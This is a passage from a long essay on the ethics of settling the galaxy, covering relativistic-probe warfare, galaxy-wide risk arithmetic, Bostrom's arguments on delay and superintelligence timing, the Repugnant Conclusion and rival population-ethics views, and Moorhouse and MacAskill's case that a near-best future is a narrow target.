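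A defender's warning time depends on the weapon, and Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would make good weapons. A 5-kilogram probe at 99% of light speed carries as much energy as about 650 megatons of TNT, roughly thirteen times the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Because the probe travels just behind the light from its launch, a settlement 100 light years away would see the launch only a year before the probe hit.

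Whether a year is enough depends on where people live. A planet can't move out of the way, and an attacker can calculate its position a century ahead. But if a space habitat saw the launch and changed its speed by a third of a metre per second, it would be 10,000 kilometres from the target point when the probe arrived. Habitats could also make small random movements constantly, in case they missed the launch. Sandberg's argument is therefore convincing for people in scattered, movable habitats and much weaker for people on planets.

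Torres's argument also depends on settlements having something to gain from attacking. A conqueror would wait centuries for the spoils and might find that the losers had destroyed them. Fear alone could still start a war, especially between neighbouring stars, where an attack would take years instead of millennia. So a settled galaxy might be largely at peace despite many local wars, but the people in those wars would not be living blissful lives.

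### Risks that grow with the number of settlements

Spreading out protects a civilization from most disasters. A supernova or a plague around one star would leave the rest of the galaxy unharmed. If each settlement has a 10% chance of dying out over some period, and the disasters are independent, the chance that a hundred settlements all die out is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

The arithmetic reverses if any one settlement can destroy all the others. Let *p* be the chance that a given settlement causes such a disaster in a century, and *N* the number of settlements. Then

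chance of a galaxy-wide disaster in a century = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*

If *p* is one in a billion, the risk is negligible for one settlement, but with 10¹¹ settlements, one around each star, disaster is practically certain within the first century. To keep the galaxy's risk to 1% per century, each settlement would need a *p* of about one in ten trillion. Even that would leave only a 37% chance of surviving for 10,000 years.

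Nobody knows whether any disaster of this kind is possible. The most extreme candidate is vacuum collapse, in which empty space changes to a more stable state and destroys everything in a bubble that grows at the speed of light. Newberry cites an upper limit of one in ten million per century for the risk, and some estimates are far lower. That limit covers only natural collapse, which doesn't become more likely as people settle more stars, but a settlement with a star's energy might be able to trigger a collapse. Self-copying weapons are a less exotic possibility, and other settlements could at least fight them.

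The obvious protection is to watch every settlement closely enough to stop it from building such a thing. Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes could stay in place almost indefinitely and might need to intervene only when someone starts a forbidden experiment. But probes that can overrule every settlement forever would also be an ideal tool for a tyrant. People who value freedom might prefer to accept some risk of disaster, but their choice would endanger everyone else in the galaxy.

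A civilization could also limit the danger by settling fewer stars. It could keep all its people around the Sun, where messages take hours instead of millennia, and leave the rest of the galaxy empty or send machines there that have no power to act on their own. If each digital person used 20 watts, 1% of the Sun's light could support about 2×10²³ of them, more than twenty trillion times Earth's present population. The Milky Way could hold a hundred billion times as many.

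## Whether a larger happy civilization is a better one

If a happy civilization stays around the Sun, the Milky Way's other stars will support no one. That is a loss only if a greater number of excellent lives makes an outcome better, as the argument for a galactic civilization assumes. Bostrom's early essay on delayed technological development, "Astronomical Waste", makes the best-known case for this assumption.

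### From empty stars to the cost of delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies costs more than ten trillion possible lives, even if all of them would be biological, because the stars' energy goes to waste in the meantime. His reasoning then runs as follows:

1. The people who could live there would have lives worth living.
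2. Each such life makes the outcome better, however many others there are and whenever it takes place.
3. So every delay in settling the stars loses an enormous amount of value.
4. Extinction would lose all of it, while any delay that people could realistically cause would lose only a tiny part.
5. So a utilitarian should care far more about reaching the stars safely than about reaching them soon.

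Suppose the stars could support a settled civilization for a billion years, and humanity has a 50% chance of settling them. The expected result is 500 million years of settled civilization. Raising the chance to 51% adds 10 million expected years. Starting a century late loses only 50, because there is a 50% chance that humanity would never have settled the stars. The extra percentage point is therefore worth 200,000 times as much as avoiding the delay, and humanity could delay settlement by almost 20 million years to get it and still gain expected years. Bostrom puts the acceptable delay at over 10 million years.

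He thinks the conclusion doesn't depend on utilitarianism. Someone who values friendship, character and beauty as well as happiness can accept it, as long as she doesn't value a life less because it is one of many or because it comes late. He adds that discounting later lives would make no difference if the discount were tiny. But if a year of settled civilization loses 1% of its value for each year that people wait for it, the same percentage point of safety justifies a delay of only two years. Most moral philosophers would reject that discount, since a toothache in the year 3000 will hurt as much as one today.

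Bostrom assumes only that the future lives would be worth living. They needn't be blissful, and this matters later.

### People who never exist

Many people would deny that each additional life makes the outcome better. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. A person who never exists suffers no disappointment and has no life that could have gone better, so an empty galaxy is worse for nobody.

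The philosopher Derek Parfit raised the main difficulty for this view in 1984 and called it the non-identity problem. Who exists depends on exactly when their parents conceive them, and almost any large policy changes the timing. Suppose a government must choose between conserving natural resources and using them up. Its choice will affect where people work, whom they marry and when they have children, so after two or three centuries nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. If the government uses up the resources, later generations will have worse lives. But conservation would not have made any of them better off, because other people would have lived instead. The strict view then implies that the outcome is no worse, which is very hard to believe.

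A galactic civilization would raise the same problem on a larger scale. Its founders might choose between customs that give people an average wellbeing of 90 and customs that give them an average of 10. Different people would be born in each case, so on a strict person-affecting view, we can't rank the happier galaxy above the other. Bostrom similarly observes in a note that there will typically be no future people whose level of wellbeing depends on what we do now.

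Defenders of the view can weaken it slightly and say that if there are going to be people anyway, it is better if they are happier, whoever they turn out to be, but that nobody has a reason to add more people. This weaker view handles both examples, so the non-identity problem doesn't prove that extra lives are good.

The philosopher John Broome raised another problem for neutrality. If adding a person leaves a world exactly as good as before, then adding someone with a wellbeing of 10 and adding the same person with a wellbeing of 90 must produce equally good worlds. But the second world is obviously better. To avoid the contradiction, one has to say that adding a happy person makes a world neither better nor worse nor equally good. That gives up the assumption that any two outcomes are comparable, which Moorhouse and MacAskill need for their numerical scale.

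### The best time to take a risk

In his 2003 essay, Bostrom also asked what follows if only people alive now count. If they will all die before anyone settles the stars, each would lose about forty years of life to extinction. That would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, and preventing it would no longer outweigh everything else. If some of them might live long enough to benefit from settling the stars, doing it sooner also matters, because people die during the delay.

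Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works this out in detail. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, then building it now increases life expectancy compared with never building it when

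(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

People could also wait before using the technology, which could make it safer. In Bostrom's model, a person has a 2.5% chance of dying during each year of waiting. Another year is worth it, roughly, if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 2.5% of the chance of success. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting another year would lower the risk by 5 percentage points, well above the threshold of about 1.25 points, so people should wait. After 9.4 years, the yearly reduction no longer exceeds the threshold, and they should go ahead even though the risk is still about 19%.

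The total view recommends very different waits. In every row of the table below, the risk falls by a tenth each year. The waits for people alive now come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The waits for the total view assume a billion years of settled civilization and no other threat to humanity during the wait.

| Risk of catastrophe today | Best wait if only people alive now count | Best wait on the total view |
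|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 147 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 160 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 169 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 173 years |

On the total view, people should wait until the risk is down to about one in a hundred million. If humanity also had a 0.1% chance each year of dying out for some unrelated reason, the wait would fall from 160 years to about 29. That is still more than forty times the eight months that suit people alive now.

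Bostrom adds several complications to the model. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, and accounting for this makes the optimal waits somewhat longer. The old and the sick should want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy. If researchers learn most about safety once they have a nearly finished system to study, people should develop it quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it. He doesn't use the model to recommend any policy, partly because a badly managed pause could make things worse.

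The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's model leaves out the concern people alive now have for future generations. If a woman cares about humanity's survival as much as about 4,000 extra years of her own life, and expects humanity to survive if nobody builds superintelligence, the highest risk she should accept falls from 97% to about 25%. Haggstrom also thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's people, a question Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss. A commenter on the paper pointed out that it covers long life and death but not outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

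In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view and wants to know what it implies. The model is useful for that purpose, and it shows that *Astronomical Waste* supports extreme patience only if one gives moral weight to people who may never exist.

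### A galaxy of barely good lives

The total view does count them, but it implies something Parfit found impossible to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) gives his original formulation: for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Parfit pictured these people eating potatoes and listening to muzak.

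The problem arises easily in a galaxy with a limited supply of energy. Suppose a posthuman needs a thousand times as much power as an ordinary digital mind, and the civilization can support either of these populations:

- **Blissful**, with 10³¹ posthumans at a wellbeing of 1,000 each
- **Drab**, with 10³⁴ ordinary minds at a wellbeing of 2 each.

Blissful contains 10³⁴ units of wellbeing and Drab contains 2×10³⁴, so Drab is better on the total view, even though everyone in Blissful is 500 times as well off as anyone in Drab. If posthumans had a wellbeing of 3,000 for the same power, Blissful would be better. The ranking depends on how much wellbeing each galaxy produces per joule, and nobody knows whether intense joy is an efficient use of energy. But at any fixed quality of life above zero, more people are always better on the total view. The view therefore supports a large civilization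 much more firmly than a blissful one.

Rejecting the total view isn't enough to escape the problem. Parfit showed that a few modest-looking steps lead to the same place:

1. Start with 10 billion people at 100.
2. Raise them all to 101 and add 90 billion people at 1. Everyone who was already there is better off, and the newcomers have lives worth living, so the change doesn't seem to make things worse.
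3. Now put all 100 billion people at 12. Total wellbeing rises from 1,100 to 1,200 billion and inequality disappears, which seems to make things better.

It follows that 100 billion people at 12 are better than 10 billion at 100. Repeating the steps leads to an immense population with lives barely above zero. Avoiding this result requires rejecting a step or denying that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next. Philosophers have tried all of these, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* notes that it has been hard to avoid the conclusion without accepting equally counterintuitive ones.

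### Critical levels, averages and variety

Critical-level views say that a life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some level *c*. The value of a population is

V = (*w*₁ − *c*) + (*w*₂ − *c*) + … + (*w*ₙ − *c*)

and the total view is the special case where *c* is zero. With a critical level of 5, each person in Blissful adds 995, which gives nearly 10³⁴ in all. Each person in Drab subtracts 3, so Drab comes to −3×10³⁴ and is much worse than an empty galaxy. Any critical level above about 1 is enough to put Blissful ahead.

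Most people want this verdict, but the critical-level view counts the existence of Drab's people as bad, even though they are all glad to be alive. Suppose the civilization instead created 10³¹ people in agony, at −100 each. Their lives would total about −10³³, so the view ranks a galaxy of agony above Drab. *Utilitarianism on the front lines* (2022) credits the economists Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber with the general point that a critical level of zero leads to the repugnant conclusion, while a positive one leads to the Very Sadistic Conclusion. On the Very Sadistic Conclusion, for any population in misery, some population of people with good lives is worse.

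The original problem can also return just above the critical level. If Drab's people were at 7 instead of 2, each would add 2, and Drab would again beat Blissful. Parfit (2016) thinks this result is significantly less repugnant if lives at the critical level are already reasonably good, as Broome supposes. That is true, but raising the level makes the other problem worse, since more good lives then count as bad additions. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) calls a high critical level a double-edged sword and proves that, given a few weak assumptions, no ranking can avoid weak forms of both conclusions.

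Variable-value views try another way out. As the survey *Population Ethics* explains, they behave like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones. One simple version multiplies the average wellbeing by

*N* × *n* / (*n* + *N*)

where *n* is the number of people and *N* sets the size at which numbers stop mattering much. If *N* is a trillion, both galaxies are far past that point. Blissful scores 1,000 trillion and Drab 2 trillion, so Blissful is 500 times better.

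But such a view gives almost no reason to settle the galaxy. A hundred trillion people would have 99% of the value that any number of people at the same average could have. The 2×10²³ digital people who could live around the Sun would have almost all of it, and filling the Milky Way would add less than one part in a hundred billion. On this view, extra people can even make things worse. If 10³⁴ people at 900 joined the 10³¹ in Blissful, the average would fall to about 900 and the score would fall too, even though nobody had lost anything and the newcomers were ecstatic.

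The verdict also depends on people the settlers will never meet. Suppose 10⁴⁰ aliens live far away at an average wellbeing of 3. Adding Blissful would raise the universe's average slightly, and adding ten times as many blissful people would raise it ten times as much. So the civilization's size matters again, and the view behaves like one with a critical level of 3. It seems odd that a civilization would have to count distant aliens before deciding whether to grow.

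MacAskill thinks these theories all leave out the value of variety. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), he compares a world of extremely diverse and excellent lives with one that contains endless copies of the best of them. Every standard theory that compares the two ranks the world of copies higher, because it has slightly more wellbeing, but he thinks the diverse world is better. On the new view he is developing with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, each experience adds value to its own kind and to similar kinds, and near-duplicates add less and less. In his simplest example, there are nine kinds of experience. Any number of copies of one kind scores below 6, while a world with all nine can score close to 9.

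On this view, Parfit's steps fail when they reduce variety. Blissful is also better than Drab, provided the posthumans differ enough from one another, because MacAskill assumes that barely good experiences cover only a small part of the range of possible experiences. Part of his defense is that this assumption gives the right answer about the repugnant conclusion, which will not persuade anyone who accepts that conclusion. He also argues, more convincingly, that some experiences, such as creative insight, are never barely good. A galaxy is then better than one star system as long as settlers keep finding new kinds of joy, and after that the extra size makes little difference.

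### Whether bliss can make up for agony

All these theories let enough happiness outweigh any amount of suffering, or at least some terrible suffering. People with suffering-focused views deny this, and on the strongest such view, no amount of bliss makes up for extreme suffering. In Ursula Le Guin's 1973 story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a joyful city depends on the misery of one child in a basement, and some citizens leave when they find out. The child gains nothing from the city's festivals, and at the worst moments she would accept no future pleasure in exchange for her suffering.

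The total view has a particularly bad answer to this. Suppose the posthumans in Blissful were replaced by 10³¹ people in torment at −1,000 and 3×10³⁶ people with barely good lives at 0.01. The torment would come to −10³⁴ and the barely good lives to 3×10³⁴, so the total would be twice that of Blissful. Forethought calls this kind of result the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and many people who accept the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion reject it.

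A galactic civilization would almost certainly contain some extreme suffering. If it has 2×10³⁴ people and only one in a trillion is in agony, then 2×10²² people are in agony, more than two trillion times the present population of the Earth. The civilization is still overwhelmingly good if one life of agony is as bad as a million blissful lives are good, but it is worse than no civilization if no number of blissful lives can outweigh one life of agony.

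Critics have made several replies.

One person in agony seems less bad than a thousand people in slightly milder agony, which seems less bad than a million people in milder pain still, and so on down to mild headaches. If no amount of pleasure can outweigh the agony but enough can outweigh a headache, then somewhere in this sequence a tiny difference in pain must determine whether pleasure can compensate for it at all. Defenders of this view can answer that there is such a point, perhaps where the pain becomes unbearable, and that it is vague in the way that baldness is.

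Families drive to the beach knowing that a crash could trap them in a burning car. They seem to think that enough fun is worth a tiny chance of agony. But people who have never been burned may not know what they are risking. Families also take most of the risk for themselves, whereas the founders of a galactic civilization would take it on behalf of others, some of whom would almost certainly suffer agony.

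**Destroying the world.** The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that someone who cared only about reducing suffering should painlessly kill everyone if he could. This is a powerful objection to treating the reduction of suffering as the whole of morality, though defenders of that view can add a prohibition on killing. The objection has little force against people who only want to leave other stars empty, because that kills nobody.

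If Pearce is right, engineers could remove the capacity for extreme suffering before anyone leaves the solar system. This is the most promising reply, because a suffering-focused person could then accept expansion without changing her values. But the capacity would have to stay removed for billions of years at every settlement, including those that tyrants take over.

MacAskill's view treats happiness and suffering alike by default, so each additional case of a familiar kind of agony adds less badness than the one before. A billion nearly identical torments would be much less than a billion times as bad as one. He admits that his view has implications about some very bad worlds that are hard to accept. Copies of a joyful life may well matter less after the first million, but a person in agony suffers just as much no matter how many others suffer in the same way.

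### Which views support a galactic civilization

The table compares a galaxy of happy people with an equally happy civilization that stays around the Sun.

| View | Blissful or Drab | The galaxy or the Sun alone |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Drab, on these numbers | Strongly supports the galaxy |
| Critical level of 5 | Blissful | Supports the galaxy if people's lives are above 5, and opposes it if they are below |
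| Variable value | Blissful | Nearly indifferent, unless there are vast populations elsewhere |
| Saturation | Blissful, if it is varied | Supports the galaxy while it adds new kinds of good experience |
| Strict person-affecting | Neither | Indifferent, apart from any benefit to people alive now |
| Person-affecting, but miserable lives count against | Whichever has fewer miserable people | Opposes the galaxy if some of its people will be miserable |
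| Strong suffering-focused | Whichever has less extreme suffering | Opposes the galaxy unless it can exclude such suffering |

The premise that a larger number of excellent lives makes a better outcome is therefore reasonable but far from established. It is strongest when the lives are well above any plausible critical level, differ from one another and include no agony, and a blissful galactic civilization could meet these conditions more easily than one that is merely large.

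Someone who is unsure which view is right can't just multiply each view's numbers by her confidence in it. The total view makes the galaxy about a hundred billion times better than the Sun alone, so even 1% confidence in it would outweigh nearly everything else. Bostrom suggests a "moral parliament", in which each view gets a number of delegates who bargain with one another. The delegates could agree to delay the probes for a century while engineers look for a way to abolish agony, since the delay would use up only about a ten-millionth of the total view's billion years. Agreeing on superintelligence would be much harder, because the delegates for people alive now would want it within those people's lifetimes.

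## Eutopia as a near-best future, and why it may be a narrow target

The moral views that disagree about settling the galaxy also disagree about how much humanity would lose by stopping at a pleasant world around the Sun. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that humanity would probably lose most of what it could have achieved. They compare a near-best future to an uninhabited island. A ship is more likely to get there if the island is large and close, if the crew can navigate, or if they can send out several boats. *No Easy Eutopia* is about the size of the island, meaning the share of futures in which humanity survives that would be very good if people tried no harder than they do today to find out what is best and bring it about.

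Many of these futures come close to the best feasible one on an easygoing moral view, but only a few do on a fussy view. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a rough threshold: a view is fussy if, on that view, the chance of a mostly great future is below 1%. A mostly great future has at least half the value of the best feasible one.

### Common-sense utopia and the 60–40 gamble

Their test case is a world they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion wonderfully happy people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others and to choose among many groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering anyone, and bargaining has replaced war. Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Amodei's cures and most of what lies behind Karnofsky's doors would fit easily into this world.

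Whether common-sense utopia counts as mostly great depends on how it compares with gambles between eutopia and extinction. If it is not mostly great, then by the earlier arithmetic, a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum summary of the essay, MacAskill and finm (2025; "finm" is Moorhouse's username) compare a guaranteed utopia with a harsher gamble that offers a 10% chance of a truly best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Their intuition strongly favours the guaranteed utopia, but they think that intuition is mistaken.

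Some of the reluctance may come from not wanting to choose such a gamble for everyone else. But suppose astronomers detect a distant civilization whose fate nobody on Earth can influence. Many people would probably still rather hear that it was certain to get common-sense utopia than that it had a 60% chance of something better and would otherwise die out. So the reluctance also reflects an intuition about how good the outcomes are, and it takes an argument to overturn that intuition.

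### Flaws that the citizens might not notice

Moorhouse and MacAskill call the natural defence of common-sense utopia "easygoing liberalism". On this view, abundance and freedom are enough, because people should be able to live as they want and it doesn't much matter what they choose. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that a society of free and happy people could still contain a terrible moral flaw.

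History gives some support to the idea that a near-best future is a narrow target. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments. These practices came from moral beliefs more than from scarcity, and often even the victims didn't see that this was wrong. Tens of billions of farmed animals now live in misery every year, and their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. People with other moral views see different catastrophes in the present. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and many socialists point to extreme inequality and alienated workers.

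These accusations can't all be right, but if even one is, the present has lost much of its possible value. They are weaker evidence about an abundant future, because abundance could remove some of the flaws without anyone becoming wiser. If meat grown without animals became cheaper than meat from animals, most factory farms would close. Abundance seems less likely to end a practice like slavery, since rich societies kept slaves for centuries.

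The treatment of digital minds could be a similar flaw in common-sense utopia. Suppose people own digital minds as they now own software. The minds don't suffer, but their lives are much worse than they could have been. If owning a being with moral status is wrong in itself, or if switching one off is a death, the society does wrong on an enormous scale while its human citizens flourish.

Giving digital minds full rights could also turn out badly, because if they could vote and multiplied much faster than humans, they would soon control the government. In the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AI successors might be empty of what people care about today, even if the successors reflected deeply and did nothing that would offend a human. Other people hope for successors radically different from us, and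 each group could regard the other's ideal future as an almost total loss.

A future could also be flawed in how it distributes space. If the first people to reach a star may keep it, a few of the fastest and greediest could end up with nearly everything. If everyone alive gets an equal share, many stars will go to people who have no use for them or will do harm with them. If nobody may settle the stars, some environmentalists will approve, but anyone who prefers a planet of happy people to bare rock will see a vast waste. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that there is often no safe option that is great according to most reasonable moral views. A society could divide the stars among the rival views, but each view's share shrinks as the number of views grows.

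They list many other possible mistakes. A free society might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries ban recreational drugs. The first generation with the power to fix its values forever might do so before thinking them through. People might also care less about later years simply because they are later. At a discount of 2% a year, everything that happens more than 300 years from now counts for less than an eighth as much as the coming year. A society that reasoned like this would use up its resources at the expense of people its citizens would never meet.

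### Five factors multiplied together

One flaw can remove most of the future's value if that value is the product of several factors rather than their sum. A world of happy, free clones might score well on happiness and freedom but be worth little because it has no diversity. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which have an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.02. They think individual lives work a little like this. Someone with good friends, interesting work, plenty of money and severe chronic pain may be closer in wellbeing to the average person than to someone with the same advantages and no pain.

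In their toy model, the value of the future is

V = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ

where each factor is independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is always 0.5, but the average value of the future is 0.5ⁿ, which halves with every added factor. With five factors the results are as follows.

| Future | Value | Share of the 99.99th-percentile value |
|---|---|---|
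| Average over all futures | 0.03 | 5% |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 | 5% |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 74% |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 | 100% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill set the value of the best feasible future at 0.48 here, but their own definition uses the 99.99th percentile, so it should be about 0.64. A mostly-great future then needs a value of at least 0.32, which only about one future in 160 reaches. About one in 3,800 is a eutopia. With their figure of 0.48, about one future in 64 would be mostly great, so the correction slightly strengthens their case that the target is narrow.

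Much of this result comes from the range of values the model allows for each factor. In the model, a future with almost no happiness is as likely as one with almost perfect happiness. If abundance and good advice kept all five factors between 0.8 and 1, the average value would be 0.59 and about 95% of futures would be mostly great. An easygoing liberal can therefore accept that the factors multiply and still expect the future to go well. To change her mind, one would have to find a factor that could easily be close to zero in a rich and free society. The treatment of digital minds might be such a factor, though happiness isn't a good candidate.

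The assumption of independence also matters. A society with honest debate and wise institutions would probably do well on most factors, and a tyrant might do badly on all of them. In the extreme case, where all five factors always have the same score, the average value rises from 1/32 to 1/6 and about 13% of futures are mostly great, even though no single factor has improved. Moorhouse makes this point himself in the comments on the forum summary, where he quotes a later essay in the series. Reality probably lies between the two cases, so mostly-great futures are more likely than the simple model implies but still uncommon if the factors range from 0 to 1.

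In the same comments, Shulman objected that if value is this fragile, there is little point in trying to repair it. If there are ten factors and each is at 0.1, the future is worth 10⁻¹⁰, and perfecting one factor raises it only to 10⁻⁹. But if humanity were on course for nearly everything it could achieve, removing a 1% risk of a permanent dictatorship would gain about 0.01, which is ten million times as much. MacAskill answered that Shulman would be right if there were a hundred factors but perhaps not if there were five. People could also prepare for cases where society has got everything right except one thing, since correcting that one would be worth a great deal.

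*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* instead points out that hundreds of factors could leave the average future with 10⁻²⁰ of the best value. About 66 factors like those in the toy model would be enough. But nobody has a principled way to count factors. "Freedom" could be one factor or ten, and splitting it up would make the future look far worse without changing anything in it.

The same reply calls it a major mistake to leave out futures worse than extinction, such as one in which people spread suffering wildlife across the universe. If one of the five factors could fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the average value of the future would be zero. But if two factors could be negative, a world that was terrible in both ways would come out as good, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Moorhouse says in the discussion thread that he and MacAskill left such futures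 out to keep their argument focused, and that they don't consider them very unlikely. The model illustrates well how one flaw could ruin a future, but it can't show how likely a good future is.

### If value grows with resources

Moorhouse and MacAskill have a second argument that doesn't depend on any list of flaws. They sort moral views by how the greatest achievable value changes with the resources a civilization controls. On a linear view, twice the resources allow twice the value, with no upper limit. The standard example is the total view, on which the value of the universe is the sum of the values of its regions.

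The affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, a perfect civilization that filled the Milky Way while the other galaxies stayed empty would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. The blissful galaxy that many writers imagine as the height of human ambition would be almost a complete failure by this measure.

Common-sense utopia does far worse. It occupies one of about 10²² star systems, so it gets at most 10⁻²² of the value. The Sun alone could support about 2×10²³ digital people, two trillion times common-sense utopia's population of a hundred billion. So if digital people can be happy, common-sense utopia achieves a tiny part of what is possible on the total view, even if nobody could ever leave the solar system.

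A civilization that filled every galaxy could still miss most of the possible value by using its resources in the wrong way. Suppose the best use of a joule is a hundred times as good as a typical use. If people devote 1% of their energy to the best use and the rest to typical ones, they achieve about 2% of the possible value. To reach half, they would have to devote about 49% of their energy to the best use. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that a mostly-great future would have to use almost all the resources within reach, though half would be enough if people used that half perfectly.

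Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses to be far better than typical ones because wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers all follow this pattern, and experiences may too. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky said that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt before his epileptic seizures. Taken literally, this would make five of those seconds more than sixty million times as valuable as five ordinary ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that both men were exaggerating, but they wonder how good experience could be in minds that differ from ordinary human minds much more than Russell's and Dostoevsky's did.

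They add that people who are unsure whether the best uses are so exceptional should still *expect* a distribution with a few extreme values, because even a small chance of enormous differences dominates the average. That is correct, but it doesn't make the target narrow. Someone who sees a 10% chance that the best uses are vastly better than the rest should also see a 90% chance that ordinary good uses come fairly close.

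Linear views also imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is almost 10¹⁷ times better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Philosophers call such views fanatical, because they let a tiny chance of an enormous prize outweigh any ordinary good. Someone with a linear view can still think it wrong to take the gamble, but she must accept that it is the better prospect, which many people find hard to believe.

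### If value has a ceiling

The obvious way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on how good things can get. Eutopia would be easy to reach if a society around one star could come close to that limit, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views with a limit are still fussy.

The most natural limit applies to the value of the whole universe, including any aliens it contains. But the universe is probably so large that humanity can change its total value only very slightly. Over such a small range, a curve that gradually flattens is almost a straight line, so this view is linear in practice, and ten extra happy planets would count almost exactly ten times as much as one.

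To avoid that result, the limit must apply only to the difference humanity makes. Such a view can give strange advice. Suppose distant aliens have created either 0 or 10 units of value, with equal probability, and humanity can choose between two policies:

- **Steady** adds 10 units whatever the aliens have done, so the universe ends up with 10 or 20.
- **Matched** adds 21 units if the aliens created nothing and 1 unit if they created 10, so the universe ends up with 21 or 11.

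Matched's worse and better outcomes both give the universe a higher value than Steady's, with the same probabilities. But if further increases in humanity's contribution soon stop mattering, a certain contribution of 10 is better than an even chance of 21 or 1. The view therefore ranks Steady higher, because it gives more weight to what humanity adds than to how good the universe is.

A reader who accepts this must still decide how to combine good things, such as flourishing lives, with bad things, such as lives of suffering. Let *g* and *b* be the amounts of each, measured in star systems. Suppose that common-sense utopia, with one star system of good and nothing bad, is worth 0.8, and that each further system closes four fifths of the remaining gap to 1. Then *x* systems of good are worth *f*(*x*) = 1 − 0.2*ˣ*. Counting good and bad separately gives

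V = *f*(*g*) − *f*(*b*)

while counting them jointly, when there is more good than bad, gives

V = *f*(*g* − *b*)

Suppose humanity could create either ten systems of good and one of bad, or five of good and none of bad. If good and bad are counted separately, the second option is far better, worth 0.9997 compared with 0.2. If they are counted jointly, both options are worth nearly 1, and the first is very slightly better.

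Separate counting makes eutopia extremely hard to reach. If a civilization fills all 10²² star systems and only one part in 10²² is bad, the bad part is as large as one star system, and the future's value falls from 1 to 0.2. With these numbers, a future can't be mostly-great if more than about 0.43 of a star system's worth of it is bad. For comparison, one part in 10²² of the world's present wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

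Joint counting makes a near-best future much easier to reach, since a large future can contain a great deal of suffering and still be nearly perfect. But it has a problem called scale tipping. Suppose a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel out some number of galaxies of joy, so that the total is worth no more than extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion people around one star would then raise the value from 0 to 0.8, which is very hard to believe when the universe still contains a million galaxies of misery.

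In the comments on the summary by MacAskill and finm, a reader called OscarD proposed a view that MacAskill recognised as a version of the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's variable-value view. On this view, one extra star system would hardly change the value of a future that already filled millions of galaxies, so it wouldn't tip the scale. MacAskill agreed, but thought the view still has to concern only the difference humanity makes and probably implies that early extinction would be good in expectation. OscarD accepted that these were important weaknesses.

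The trouble with extinction affects many views that limit good without limiting bad. If the best future is worth 1 and the worst −10,000, a chance of just over one in 10,000 of the worst future outweighs near certainty of the best. Limiting the bad as well removes this problem, but then more suffering hardly counts once a world is terrible enough. A view that counts good and bad separately could therefore recommend adding any amount of agony in return for a little joy. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* raises the same dilemma for MacAskill's newer saturation view. If the badness of suffering has a limit, a billion tortured lives could count the same as a trillion, and if it has none, tiny chances of immense suffering dominate every decision.

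The table applies these views to the two futures that matter most here, using the numbers above.

| View | Common-sense utopia | A perfect Milky Way | What a mostly-great future requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10⁻²² or less | One 20-billionth | At least half of all reachable resources, used almost perfectly |
| Limit on the whole universe | About the same as linear | About the same as linear | About the same as linear |
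| Limit on humanity's difference, separate counting | 0.8 | Nearly 1 | Almost nothing bad anywhere |
| Limit on humanity's difference, joint counting | 0.8 | Nearly 1 | Slightly more good than bad |

A blissful galaxy is therefore an odd target on any of these views, because it is either 20 billion times too small or about a hundred billion times larger than necessary. Someone could choose a limit that a civilization approaches only when it fills one galaxy, but it is hard to see why the size of the Milky Way in particular would matter morally.

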